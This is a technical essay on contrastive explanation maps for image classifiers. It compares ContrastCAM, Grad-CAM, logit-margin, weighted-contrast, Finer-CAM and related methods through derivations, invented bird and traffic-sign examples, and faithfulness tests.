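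The problem is less severe for a picture labelled "gown". The same network classifies it as a hoopskirt (0.54), ahead of gown (0.22), groom (0.14) and lakeside (0.09). For "Why hoopskirt, rather than gown?", hoopskirt has 69% of the weight and groom 18%, so a ContrastCAM map could show some heat on a man's face.

Counting the third class is defensible. ContrastCAM is based on the idea that contrast is the change that would make the network output Q, and in the fox photograph "flamingo" would have to score higher than "fox" as well as "spoonbill". The weights are reasonable for that purpose, but someone who asks why the network chose spoonbill rather than flamingo is usually asking only about those two classes.

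To set it aside in the loss too, we can compute the softmax over P and Q alone:

$$J_2 = -\log\frac{e^{y_Q}}{e^{y_P}+e^{y_Q}} = \log\big(1+e^{\,y_P-y_Q}\big)$$

This signal weights the logit of P by +*w* and the logit of Q by −*w*, where *w* is the probability of P given that the class is either P or Q. After rescaling, the map is identical to the one from the logit margin. Conditioning on P or Q also fits Hitchcock's proposal, which takes for granted that one of them happened.

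*Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) describes ContrastCAM's signal as the derivative of a loss "between the two classes". This is accurate for $J_2$ but not for the usual cross-entropy over all classes. For regression, ContrastCAM uses a squared-error loss, which has a different gradient. The margin takes no more computation than the loss, so I see no reason to prefer the loss for a question with a named foil.

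### When Q equals P

If Q equals P, the weights become $p - e_P$, or

$$-(1-p_P)\Big[\,e_P - \sum_{s\neq P}\frac{p_s}{1-p_P}\,e_s\Big]$$

The map then highlights what favours the other classes over P. This fits the interpretation in the ContrastCAM papers that the map shows what keeps the network from being fully confident. The factor in front shrinks as confidence grows, from 0.128 in the bird example to 0.001 for a network that is 99.9% confident. Rescaling the map hides this difference.

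### Why a single logit is a poor target

In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) arrived at the expression in brackets by asking what is wrong with explaining one logit at a time.

The argument starts with a linear classifier, where each logit is a weighted sum of features and feature *i* contributes $w_i^c x_i$ to the logit of class *c*. If we add the same amount δ to the feature's weight for every class, all the logits change by $\delta x_i$, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. But the feature's contribution to each logit has also changed by $\delta x_i$, and we can make it as large as we like without affecting any prediction.

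In the bird example, adding 3 to the patch's weight for all three classes raises the logits from 3.5, 1.5 and −1 to 6.5, 4.5 and 2. Spoonbill's probability stays at 0.872, but in the Grad-CAM map the patch goes from −0.5 to 2.5 and becomes hotter than the neck. The ContrastCAM and logit-margin maps don't change, because each combines the classes with weights that sum to zero, so the added amounts cancel.

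Wang and Wang also argue from two-class classifiers. Such a network can have a single output *y*, with $1/(1+e^{-y})$ as the probability of one class, so explaining *y* explains the decision. If the network instead has two logits and a softmax, the difference $y_1 - y_2$ takes the place of *y*, and neither logit alone is enough to explain the decision.

The first argument describes a possibility that ordinary training makes less of a worry in practice. For a picture with a given label, gradient descent changes the last layer's weights in proportion to $p - e_{\text{label}}$, whose entries sum to zero, so training doesn't build up a large amount common to all 1,000 classes. But it can easily build up an amount common to a few similar classes, such as the body's equal contribution to the spoonbill and flamingo scores.

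Wang and Wang also tested the difference between logits and probabilities on nine convolutional networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. They changed every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction given by each signal's gradient. Their contrastive signal raised the target class's probability and the network's accuracy more than the alternatives did, whereas raising the logit didn't reliably increase either. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, obtained similar results after correcting an equation and tripling the published pixel limit. Wang and Wang confirmed that they had used the larger limit. The experiment shows that a higher logit doesn't always mean a higher probability, but it is weaker evidence about explanations, since following the gradient of a probability should be expected to raise that probability.

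### Mean, max and weighted contrast

Wang and Wang compare three ways of subtracting the other classes from P. With *C* classes in total, they are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean contrast:}\quad & m^P - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{s\neq P} m^s\\
\text{max contrast:}\quad & m^P - m^{r}, \quad\text{where } r \text{ is the runner-up}\\
\text{weighted contrast:}\quad & m^P - \sum_{s\neq P}\alpha_s\, m^s, \quad\text{where } \alpha_s = \frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k\neq P}e^{y_k}}
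\end{aligned}$$

Mean contrast gives all the other classes equal weight, however plausible each one is for the image. On a network trained to recognise 200 bird species, it gave almost the same maps as Grad-CAM. Wang and Wang attribute this to the positive and negative contributions of the other 199 classes largely cancelling out.

The zero-sum updates explain why the cancellation is so nearly complete. If the maps for all classes add up to roughly zero, the maps for the other 199 classes must add up to about $-m^P$, so their average is about $-m^P/199$. Subtracting that average multiplies the map for P by about 1.005, which makes no visible difference.

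Max contrast is the difference between the predicted class's logit and the runner-up's, with the runner-up as Q. Wang and Wang object that it ignores the remaining classes, and that the maps for the two most probable classes are exact inverses of each other. The second objection is weak when the user has named a foil, because whatever favours spoonbill over flamingo should count equally against flamingo over spoonbill.

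Weighted contrast is meant for the broader question "Why P, and not any other class?" In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a bird's head supports both the most probable species, groove-billed ani, and the third most probable, shiny cowbird. Weighted contrast shows that the head supports the cowbird more. Max contrast misses this because it compares the ani only with the second most probable species.

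Computing weighted contrast directly would take a separate map for every class. Wang and Wang prove that backpropagating the softmax probability of P gives the same result in one pass. The slopes of that probability are

$$\frac{\partial p_P}{\partial y_P} = p_P(1-p_P), \qquad \frac{\partial p_P}{\partial y_s} = -p_P\,p_s \quad (s\neq P)$$

Dividing them all by $p_P(1-p_P)$ leaves 1 for P and $-p_s/(1-p_P)$ for each other class. The denominator of the softmax cancels in this fraction, so it equals $\alpha_s$. Grad-CAM's averaging and weighting steps are linear and preserve the equality up to a constant factor, which rescaling removes. (Wang and Wang leave out the final ReLU, since they also want to see the negative regions.)

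A ContrastCAM map is therefore the weighted contrast for *Q* with its sign reversed, multiplied by $1-p_Q$. Backpropagating $-p_Q$ would give the same map after rescaling, but its gradient nearly vanishes when *Q* is very improbable, a problem that the logarithm in ContrastCAM's loss avoids.

A similar numerical problem affects $p_P$ when the network is almost certain. If the software rounds $p_P$ to 1, the gradient is zero and the map is blank. The log-odds of P have exactly the weights of weighted contrast and no shrinking factor:

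$$\log\frac{p_P}{1-p_P} = y_P - \log\sum_{s\neq P}e^{y_s}$$

To avoid the rounding error, the code should compute the right-hand side directly from the logits.

Here are the signals side by side for the spoonbill, with flamingo as the foil where the signal takes one:

| Signal | Neck | Each body cell | Patch | Body's heat relative to neck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoonbill logit (Grad-CAM) | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 50% |
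| Mean contrast | 2.25 | 1 | −1 | 44% |
| Weighted contrast | 2.46 | 0.15 | −0.58 | 6% |
| Logit margin | 2.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0% |
| ContrastCAM's loss | 2.19 | −0.02 | −0.43 | 0% |

Flamingo is the runner-up, so max contrast is the same as the logit margin here. Weighted contrast highlights the body slightly because fox has 8% of the opposing weight, and the body is good evidence against a fox.

Eriksson and colleagues confirmed that mean contrast barely changes the Grad-CAM map and that max contrast gives inverse maps for the top two classes. Their heat maps had much larger negative areas than the originals, probably because the maps were displayed differently. The original paper doesn't describe its display method in detail. They also found that the softmax signal worked on a vision transformer when they used the outputs of a late attention block in place of convolutional activation maps.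 But with a modified version of another method, FullGrad, every value in the maps was negative until they normalised them.

### Contrasting P with "not P"

Other researchers had used contrastive signals before ContrastCAM, mostly to separate objects in one picture. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) replaced gradients with a random walk that starts at the output for one class and moves down through the network. At each step, the probability of moving to a unit is proportional to its activation times its connecting weight, or zero if the weight is negative. The heat in a cell is the probability that the walk reaches it.

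In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the plain map for "elephant" also covered the zebra. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore added an imaginary "non-elephant" output, which has the elephant output's weights with their signs reversed, and subtracted its map from the elephant map. Because the walk's probabilities are linear in the starting signal, one backward pass can compute this difference.

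The Pointing Game counts how often a map's hottest point falls on the named object. With VGG-16 on COCO, a collection of crowded everyday scenes, the contrastive version raised accuracy on this test from 39.5% to 49.6%. But when the task was to draw boxes around whole objects in ImageNet pictures, its error rate was 57.0%, compared with 38.7% for the plain version, because it tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

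The same trick doesn't help Grad-CAM. Flipping the sign of the weights flips the sign of the total in every cell, so the subtraction $m^P - (-m^P)$ gives $2m^P$, the same map doubled. Zhang, Lin and colleagues observed this with CAM, whose accuracy stayed at 61.9%. Their method benefits because it discards negative weights before the subtraction.

"Not P" is also a poor substitute for a named foil. In the bird example, the walk from spoonbill reaches the neck with probability 0.5 and each body cell with probability 0.25. The walk from "non-spoonbill" goes only to the patch, so subtracting it leaves the body in the map. Subtracting the walk from *flamingo* would remove the body, because that walk reaches each body cell with probability 0.5.

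*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) applies the idea to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a class's logit and divides it among the units of each earlier layer according to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. Gu and colleagues found that the maps for a network's top three classes, and even for ten classes chosen at random, were almost identical. They attribute this to the ReLU and pooling layers, which restrict relevance to the same units whatever the class.

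Their contrastive version, CLRP, subtracts a map for the opposite of P. One variant spreads P's score equally over all the other classes, as in mean contrast, and the other reverses P's weights. Both variants separated zebras from elephants. But Gu and colleagues concede that maps for similar classes still look similar, which seriously limits the method for questions about spoonbills and flamingos. With 1,000 classes, the first variant gives flamingo only 1/999 of the opposing weight.

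*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) criticises the equal split. It uses a small invented network to show that penalties from irrelevant classes can cancel the most important feature and shift its relevance to the wrong input. Its method, SGLRP, starts LRP with the gradient of the softmax probability, so it penalises each competing class in proportion to that class's probability. Wang and Wang's weighted contrast, published three years later, uses the same weights.

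In Iwana and colleagues' examples, the map for "spider web" leaves out almost all of the spider. SGLRP also did better than CLRP on a water ouzel, a bird class in ImageNet alongside about 60 others. SGLRP did badly when the object filled the picture or was a minor part of it. In a picture with some chocolate sauce, for example, the competing classes overwhelmed the target. Wang and Wang consider SGLRP insufficiently justified because it uses the softmax gradient only as a starting value for LRP's rules.

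### Subtracting similar classes

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, return to the logit margin, with an adjustable strength γ:

$$s = y_P - \gamma\, y_Q$$

Finer-CAM is equivalent to Grad-CAM when γ = 0 and uses the full margin when γ = 1. Its motivating example is a blue grosbeak, which resembles another blue bird, the grandala. The Grad-CAM maps for the two species are nearly identical and centre on the blue body, while Finer-CAM highlights the wings, where the colours differ.

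The choice of foil changes which region Finer-CAM highlights. For an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlights the neck and chest. Finer-CAM highlights the wing when the foil is a Patagonian sierra finch, the head when it is a canary, and the back when it is a bananaquit.

By default, Finer-CAM sets γ to 0.6 and averages the contrasts with three similar classes. To evaluate it, Zhang, Gu and colleagues covered the hottest 5% of pixels and measured how much further the probability of P fell than that of the most similar class. On a set of 525 bird species, the results were:

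| Foil | Relative drop in probability |
|---|---|
| None (Grad-CAM) | 0.174 |
| Second most probable class | 0.198 |
| Third most probable class | 0.178 |
| Fourth most probable class | 0.174 |
| Average of all three | 0.192 |

The gain disappears by the fourth class, which supports the advice to choose a close foil. But Zhang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours the second class by design, because subtracting that class directly optimises the measure.

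A γ below 1 leaves some shared evidence in the map. With γ = 0.6 and flamingo as the foil, the bird example gives 2.3 for the neck and 0.4 for each body cell, so each body cell is 17% as hot as the neck. The body's heat may help viewers see where the neck belongs, but it isn't evidence for spoonbill over flamingo. The weights also no longer sum to zero, which brings back part of Wang and Wang's problem. Adding 3 to the patch's weight for every class would raise its total from −0.5 to 0.7 and make the patch visible.

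The subtraction has to come before the ReLU. Zhang, Gu and colleagues found that subtracting one finished map from another gave noisy results. Subtracting finished maps also loses evidence against the foil. With fox as Q, the margin gives each body cell 1 − (−1) = 2, as much as the neck. But in the finished fox map, the ReLU has already replaced the −1 with 0, so the difference for each body cell is only 1.

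Finer-CAM can use a foil outside a fixed list of labels, because CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, can provide a "logit" for any phrase. Contrasting "red epaulets" with "bird" located the red shoulder patches on a bird, while Grad-CAM's map for "red epaulets" alone was weak.

### Which signal for which question

| Question | Signal to backpropagate | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
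| Why P? | $y_P$ (Grad-CAM) | Features that P shares with similar classes can be the hottest |
| Why P, rather than Q? | $y_P - y_Q$ (logit margin) | If Q is remote, the map may mostly show P's own features or evidence against Q |
| Why P, rather than Q, with some of the shared features still visible? | $y_P - \gamma y_Q$ (Finer-CAM with one foil) | Viewers may take the remaining shared features for differences |
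| Why P, rather than its closest rival? | $y_P - y_r$ (max contrast) | The runner-up may not be the class that the user had in mind |
| Why not Q? | $-\log p_Q$ (ContrastCAM) | As an answer to "Why P, rather than Q?", it includes evidence for third classes when $p_P/(1-p_Q)$ is well below 1 |
| Why P, and not any other class? | Log-odds of P, or $p_P$ (weighted contrast) | The map mixes several foils, so heat needn't separate P from any particular one |
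| Why P, and not the average other class? | $y_P$ minus the mean of the other logits (mean contrast) | With many classes, the map is almost the same as Grad-CAM's |
| Where is P, and not some other object? | P minus "not P" (contrastive excitation backprop) | Features that P shares with a similar class can remain |
| What keeps the network from being surer of P? | $-\log p_P$ (ContrastCAM with Q = P) | Rescaling makes a negligible doubt look important |

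## Reading a ContrastCAM map

The class weights determine what a red patch can mean, but someone still has to turn the patch into a statement about the network. Prabhushankar and colleagues did so for these classification maps, among others:

| Picture | Network | Foil | Where the heat falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullmastiff beside a cat | VGG-16, 1,000 ImageNet classes | Boxer | The dog's snout |
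| The same picture | The same network | Bullmastiff (Q = P) | The cat |
| Rock layers with a fault | VGG-16 with a new last layer, 4 classes | Salt dome | The line of the fault |
| No-right-turn sign | Small traffic-sign network, 14 classes | A similar sign | The missing bottom part of the arrow |
| Bugatti Veyron convertible | VGG-16 with a new last layer, 196 classes | The coupe | The roof |
| The same car | The same network | An Audi or a Volvo | The hood |

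### From a place to a reason

The boxer map supports the modest conclusion that something around the snout counts against "boxer". It could be the snout's length, its colour or the folds of skin beside it. AlRegib and Prabhushankar say the heat in their own map for this question lies on the jowls and the cat. The snout and jowls are next to each other, and a map this coarse may not separate them.

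With Q = P, the map shows what favours the other classes over bullmastiff, and a cat is an obvious candidate. If the cat is responsible, erasing it should raise the probability of "bullmastiff", which is easy to check. The heat doesn't always fall on a second object. In Yu's Q = P maps of a spoonbill, a bulbul and a cock, it fell on the spoonbill's head, the bulbul's tail, and the cock's tail and background. These parts may resemble other species, or rescaling may have exaggerated negligible uncertainty.

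The seismic picture shows layers of underground rock. A fault is a crack along which the layers have shifted, and a salt dome is a body of salt that has pushed up through them. AlRegib and Prabhushankar point out that the Grad-CAM map for "fault" covers a region that someone could mistake for a salt dome, while the contrastive map follows the fault itself. The break in the layers may favour "fault" over "salt dome" in particular, or over every other class. If the contrastive maps for the network's other two classes also follow the fault, the break is not specific to the comparison with "salt dome".

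In the car maps, the heat is on the roof when the foil is the coupe and on the hood when it is an Audi or a Volvo, so the maps aren't simply marking whatever is typical of a Bugatti. Prabhushankar and colleagues add that the Bugatti's hood slopes while the hoods of the other two are boxy. That is a sensible guess based on knowing what the cars look like, but the maps show only the location.

### All 999 foils at once

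Prabhushankar and colleagues also show the mean and variance of the maps for all 999 foils to illustrate that most foils give the same explanation for the dog photograph.

The class weights explain why. With $m^c_{ij}$ again for the total that Grad-CAM gives a cell for class *c*, the ContrastCAM total before the ReLU is

$$\sum_c p_c\, m^c_{ij} - m^Q_{ij}$$

The first term is the same for every foil, and it is close to $m^P_{ij}$ if the network is confident. The second term averages to roughly zero over the foils if the maps for all the classes sum to nearly zero, as zero-sum training encourages. For any network that meets both conditions, the mean map should therefore look like the Grad-CAM map, even if the network has learned nothing useful about boxers.

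Only the second term changes with the foil, so the variance in a cell is the variance of $m^Q_{ij}$ across the foils. P affects it only because P is excluded from the foils. The ReLU and any rescaling of the separate maps make this approximate. The variance map shows where the activations contribute differently to different classes.

Prabhushankar and colleagues multiplied the variance by 5 to make the variance map readable, so its colours aren't comparable with those of the mean map. Variance also makes differences look small because it squares them. If a cell's heat is 0.5 in half the maps and 0.9 in the other half, its variance is only 0.04. The standard deviation, here 0.2, is on the same scale as the heat and would be easier to read.

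In *VOICE*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) interpret the variance as the uncertainty of an explanation. For the same photograph and VGG-16, the variance is high around the dog's snout, and they infer that the network is uncertain about the snout because other breeds have similar ones. But high variance could equally mean that the snout is strong evidence for some classes and against others, and this interpretation fits the boxer map better.

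The choice of foils makes the word "uncertainty" harder to justify. The foils include every class with a probability above 0.00001, because higher thresholds gave worse maps and lower ones made no visible difference. A class with a probability of 1 in 50,000 hardly adds to the network's uncertainty, yet its map counts as much in the variance as the map for the second most probable class.

The variance is somewhat related to errors. On 500 random ImageNet images, Prabhushankar and AlRegib measured the overlap between VGG-16's Grad-CAM maps and the variance maps, as a share of the total area the two covered. The overlap averaged 0.39 for correct predictions and 0.52 for wrong ones. These are averages, so they don't show what the variance means at a particular spot in one image, such as a dog's snout.

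### Missing features

A map can't highlight a feature that isn't in the image, such as the missing part of an arrow, or the Bugatti's roof if its top is down. The heat in a cell is a sum of channel weights multiplied by activations, and an activation is zero when the channel doesn't detect its pattern. An absent feature therefore adds nothing to the sum, however much its presence would have changed the scores. If a cell is hot, some channel has detected something there, perhaps the plain white area below the arrow, the point where its shaft stops, or the sky above an open car.

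The features that appear in place of an absent one can be good evidence that it is absent. For example, a network can learn that white paint in a certain place means there is no arrow there. But an absence can show up in the map only if the network has a channel for what replaces the missing feature.

### No left turn, rather than stop

AlRegib and Prabhushankar's traffic-sign example depends entirely on something missing from the image. They asked "Why No-Left, rather than Stop?", although their text calls the pictured sign "No-Right". The map highlights the bottom left corner, whereas most people would answer that the sign doesn't have the word STOP on it.

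Prabhushankar and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The stop sign is the only one of the 14 sign types with an octagonal outline, which they mistakenly call hexagonal. They say the network learned to look for a straight edge at the bottom left and rules out "stop" when that edge is missing. In their conference talk, they describe the stop sign as the only type with a straight bottom-left edge. AlRegib and Prabhushankar repeated this in a 2024 tutorial without adding a test.

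*CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) describes the dataset and the network in details that make the explanation plausible. The signs are cropped from street scenes, and the smallest crops are 3 × 7 pixels, too small to read the letters. An outline or a colour would be a more dependable cue. The network has only two convolutional layers, so its channels probably respond to simple patterns such as edges rather than whole words.

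Other details count against this explanation. The 14 sign types also include yield, a triangle pointing down, and parking, a square. Both have straight edges at the lower left, so the claim in the talk is too strong, although the stop sign may still be the only octagon. An octagon also has four slanted edges, and the explanation doesn't account for why the network would use only one.

The map is also consistent with the network using other cues in that corner. One is colour, since a stop sign is red almost to its edge, while a no-left-turn sign has a red ring around a white centre. Others are the curve of the ring, the background outside it, and the foot of the arrow.

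Nor does the map show that the letters are unimportant. Take an invented network that, like the one in the bird example, averages each channel over a 2 × 2 grid:

| Channel | Weight for no left turn | Weight for stop | Activation in this picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved edge | 1 | −1 | 4 in the bottom left cell, 0 elsewhere |
| Letters | 0 | 6 | 0 everywhere |

The logits are 1 for "no left turn" and −1 for "stop", a margin of 2. The map for the margin gives 2 to the bottom left cell and 0 to the others, so all the heat is in that corner. Removing the curve would lower the margin by 2, to zero. Adding letters with an activation of 4 in one cell would lower it by 6, and the network would predict "stop". The map doesn't show this larger effect because the letters aren't in the image.

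Absent features still show up in the channel weights, which are 0.5 for the curve and −1.5 for the letters. A reader can therefore list the channels with large negative weights and almost no activation, and look at which training pictures activate them. This can suggest what is missing, though not where it would have been. Some methods are designed to identify absent features directly.

To confirm that the network uses the outline, we would have to change the outline and leave everything else the same:

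- Draw four versions of one sign, round or octagonal, with or without the word STOP, in the same colours and against the same background. If the outline matters and the letters don't, only the change of shape should alter the margin between "no left turn" and "stop".
- Straighten one corner of the round sign at a time. On AlRegib and Prabhushankar's account, the bottom left should have the largest effect.
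- Make the white centre red without changing the outline. A large drop in the margin would show that colour matters too.
- Mirror a real stop sign. This keeps the octagon and reverses the letters, so a large change in the margin would count against the outline being the only cue. A small change would be less informative, because mirrored letters have many of the same strokes.

The claim about the training data needs a separate test. If the network relies on the octagon because no other class has one, retraining it with a second class of octagonal signs should make it rely on something else.

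### Why 0.58, rather than 1?

Prabhushankar and colleagues also applied ContrastCAM to a network that estimates image quality. The network, DIQaM-FR, compares a damaged picture with the original and outputs a score, and they treat P and Q as numbers from 0 to 1. A photograph of a lighthouse, damaged by lossy compression, scored 0.58. The Grad-CAM map covers essentially the whole picture. The contrastive maps are more selective:

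| Question | Regions that Prabhushankar and colleagues single out |
|---|---|
| Why 0.58, rather than 1? | Lighthouse, cliff, parts of the sky |
| Why 0.58, rather than 0.75? | Lighthouse, houses |
| Why 0.58, rather than 0.5? | Lighthouse, sky |
| Why 0.58, rather than 0.25? | Lighthouse, cliff, sky |

The researchers conclude that damage to the lighthouse lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.58, and that the cliff and parts of the sky also keep the score from reaching 1.

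This is surprising, because the loss for a score is the squared error, $J = (P-Q)^2$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = 2(P-Q)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Q appears only in the factor in front, which is the same for every cell and channel. For a single score, every foil should therefore give the same map up to scale and sign. With P = 0.58, the factor is −0.84 for Q = 1, −0.34 for 0.75, 0.16 for 0.5 and 0.66 for 0.25. The maps for 1 and 0.75 should have identical shapes, one about 2.5 times as strong as the other, and rescaling would make them indistinguishable. (For Q = P, the factor is zero and the map is blank.)

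One possible explanation for the differences is that Prabhushankar and colleagues display the maps without normalising them, so a weak region might be visible for Q = 1 and too faint to see for Q = 0.75. But a difference in scale would brighten or dim every region together, so it can't easily explain why the houses stand out without the sky at Q = 0.75, and the sky without the houses at Q = 0.5.

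The network also analyses the picture in patches. If the loss compares Q with each patch's own score $P_i$, the factor becomes $2(P_i-Q)$ and differs from patch to patch. Here is an invented example in which the patch scores average 0.58 and "strength" stands for the map of the patch's own score:

| Region | Patch score | Strength | Q = 1 | Q = 0.75 | Q = 0.5 | Q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
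| Lighthouse | 0.62 | 3 | −2.28 | −0.78 | 0.72 | 2.22 |
| Houses | 0.38 | 1 | −1.24 | −0.74 | −0.24 | 0.26 |
| Cliff | 0.60 | 1 | −0.80 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Sky | 0.72 | 1.5 | −0.84 | −0.09 | 0.66 | 1.41 |

If a viewer can see only values beyond ±0.5, this reproduces the published descriptions, except that the houses also appear at Q = 1. In the talk, Prabhushankar and colleagues attribute the Q = 1 map to all the distortions in the foreground, which would include the houses. The sky disappears at 0.75 because its own score is close to 0.75. The cliff appears in only some of the maps because it is weak and the display isn't normalised. Both features are needed to get all four patterns.

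That makes patch scores the more likely explanation but doesn't prove they are the right one. A single score could produce similar descriptions if some parts of the lighthouse and the sky raised it and others lowered it. The paper doesn't specify whether the loss uses the patch scores or the overall score, or how the display treats negative totals. It says only that the colour maps differ for P > Q and P < Q, and that overlapping patches make the result smoother.

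Dividing the map for Q = 1 by the map for Q = 0.75, before any ReLU, would show whether both maps come from a single score. If they do, the ratio should be about 2.5 everywhere. In the invented example with patches, it ranges from 1.7 for the houses to 9.3 for the sky.

If patch scores are the cause, a plain map of those scores would answer the question more directly. The houses' score of 0.38 already shows that they lower the average, without anyone having to choose a Q.

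### A reading guide

These checks help to avoid the commonest mistakes with a new map:

1. Check the sign. Cover the reddest region and run the network again: the logit of P should lose ground to the logit of Q. If it gains, the code may have the sign reversed.

2. Find out what zero looks like. Yu's code uses a colour scale that runs from blue to red, so blue covers both the regions that had no effect and those that favoured Q, which the ReLU set to zero.

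3. Put maps for different foils on one scale before comparing them, because rescaling each map separately hides how strong its signal was.

4. Don't trust the edges of a red area. They depend on the cut-off and on how the software stretches a coarse grid. Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested a Swin Transformer, a patch-based classifier, with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. With a cut-off at 10% heat, the overlap with the variance map was 14% *lower* for wrong predictions than for correct ones. At 50%, it was 25% *higher*. They blame the low-cut-off result on spurious overlap from stretching a 7 × 7 grid to 224 × 224 pixels.

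5. If the map is blank, print the lowest and highest totals before the ReLU. If they are all zero, there was no signal, as when Q = P and the software has rounded the probability to 1. If they are negative, the active features favour Q, and P may be winning because of something absent. For a network that averages its final maps, a blank margin map is suspicious. Leaving aside added constants, the totals sum to the logit margin, which is positive, so at least one cell should be too.

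6. If the map looks like Grad-CAM's, try a closer foil. If two very different foils give exactly the same map, suspect the code, which may be ignoring Q.

7. If the heat is on the background, consider the possible causes separately. The network may be using the background as a cue, which replacing the background would test. The background may contain an object from a third class, in which case backpropagating the logit margin should reduce the heat. Or the background may be visible where a feature of Q would have been, like the sky above an open car, and adding that feature to the picture would test this.

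## Testing whether a contrastive map is faithful and useful

A contrastive map can misrepresent what the network depends on, and careful reading won't correct that, so the method also needs testing. There is little direct evidence that ContrastCAM's maps are faithful or useful. Prabhushankar and colleagues published example maps but no scores. In 2022, two of them acknowledged that no evaluation metrics had been designed specifically for contrastive explanations, and said the difficulty was defining a task that such explanations should help with. Among the methods since 2017 that they surveyed, ContrastCAM was by their count the only one whose developers had evaluated it in just one way, by showing examples to readers.

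Later researchers have measured close relatives of ContrastCAM, and one of their tests turns out to apply to ContrastCAM as well.

### What a test has to measure

Many tests of heat maps erase part of the picture, run the network again and record what happens to the score of P. For a contrastive map, this is the wrong quantity. Here is what happens in the invented bird network from earlier if we erase the neck or the body:

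| Erased | Spoonbill logit | Flamingo logit | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Neck | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Body | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The neck and the body are equally important to the spoonbill logit, but only the neck affects the margin over flamingo. A map that highlighted the body would therefore pass the usual test and still be a bad answer to "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?".

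A masking test also can't show whether the network uses sensible features. The same two ContrastCAM researchers describe a COVID patient's scan on which two heat-map methods both missed the region that showed the disease. The network still classified both masked scans correctly, and the method whose masked scan it classified with higher confidence got the better score. They call this a failure of the metric. But if the network relied on the wrong features, a map that highlights those features is faithful, and the fault lies with the network.

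### The blurring and masking test

Wang and Wang designed a test around the two most probable classes, $t_1$ and $t_2$. It measures the relative probability of each class, averaged over many pictures:

$$\bar p_{t_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{y_{t_i}}}{e^{y_{t_1}}+e^{y_{t_2}}}\right]$$

For any one picture, the relative probability of two classes depends only on the logit margin between them. Wang and Wang made a plain Grad-CAM map and a weighted-contrast map for each class, both without the final ReLU. They then blurred everything except the regions where the map was positive, which should raise the class's relative probability. Keeping only the negative regions should lower it. They left out pictures whose second class had a probability of 0.1 or less.

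In one photograph, the network gave northern fulmar a probability of 0.731 and black-footed albatross 0.221. Blurring everything that the plain map marked as evidence against albatross should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell below 0.05. Blurring based on the weighted map raised it to 0.835.

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test with VGG-16 on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They altered the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so that neither could gain an advantage by keeping more of the picture. With Gaussian blur, they found:

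| Class | Regions kept | Original picture | Plain Grad-CAM | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | Positive | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Most probable | Negative | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second | Positive | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second | Negative | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Filling the unwanted regions with zeros or with the average colour, instead of blurring them, changed the weighted figures by less than 0.03.

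In the last row, keeping only the evidence against the second class should make that class less probable, but with the plain map its probability rose from 0.288 to 0.402. This is probably because blurring most of the bird destroys the information that separates the two species, so the relative probabilities drift towards 0.5. The same drift might explain most of the plain map's rise to 0.461. It can't explain the weighted map's 0.759, which is well past 0.5, or its 0.199, which is further from 0.5 than the original probability.

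The last row is also the one that tests ContrastCAM. Apart from scale, a ContrastCAM map is the weighted contrast for Q with its sign reversed, so it highlights exactly the regions that weighted contrast counts against Q. When Q is the second class, keeping the negative regions means keeping what ContrastCAM would highlight and blurring everything else. Wang and Wang's original experiment gives the relative probability of Q for five datasets:

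| Dataset | Original picture | Regions against Q, plain Grad-CAM | Regions against Q, weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 0.290 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

Prabhushankar and colleagues also used the car dataset and VGG-16 for their own examples. On all five datasets, the regions that ContrastCAM would highlight favour the other classes over Q, at least when Q is a serious rival. This is better evidence than a set of example pictures, but it shows only that the highlighted regions are enough to favour P over Q. Other parts of the picture may favour P just as strongly. To find out whether the network needs the highlighted regions, we would have to remove them and keep the rest.

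### When one class dominates

Eriksson and colleagues also ran the test on the pictures that the 0.1 threshold excludes, where the relative probability of the top class averaged 0.985. Keeping the positive regions gave 0.981 with the plain map and 0.979 with the weighted one, so weighted contrast no longer had an advantage. For the negative regions, it kept some of its advantage, with 0.442 for the plain map and 0.351 for the weighted one.

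The positive half of this test could hardly have shown an advantage, because 0.985 leaves almost no room for an increase. The logit margin has no such ceiling and would be a better measure for confident predictions. But Eriksson and colleagues also could see no difference between the two kinds of map when the second class had a probability near zero. They suggest that the remaining classes are then about equally improbable, and that their maps largely cancel when weighted contrast averages them.

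They also found that gradients tend to be larger for classes with higher logits. From a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they estimate that a dominant class's explanation would be three to four times as strong as the others. Subtracting a weak map from a strong one changes the strong map little. They suggest scaling the maps to the same strength before subtracting, but then the difference between two maps would no longer add up to the logit margin in a network that averages its final activation maps.

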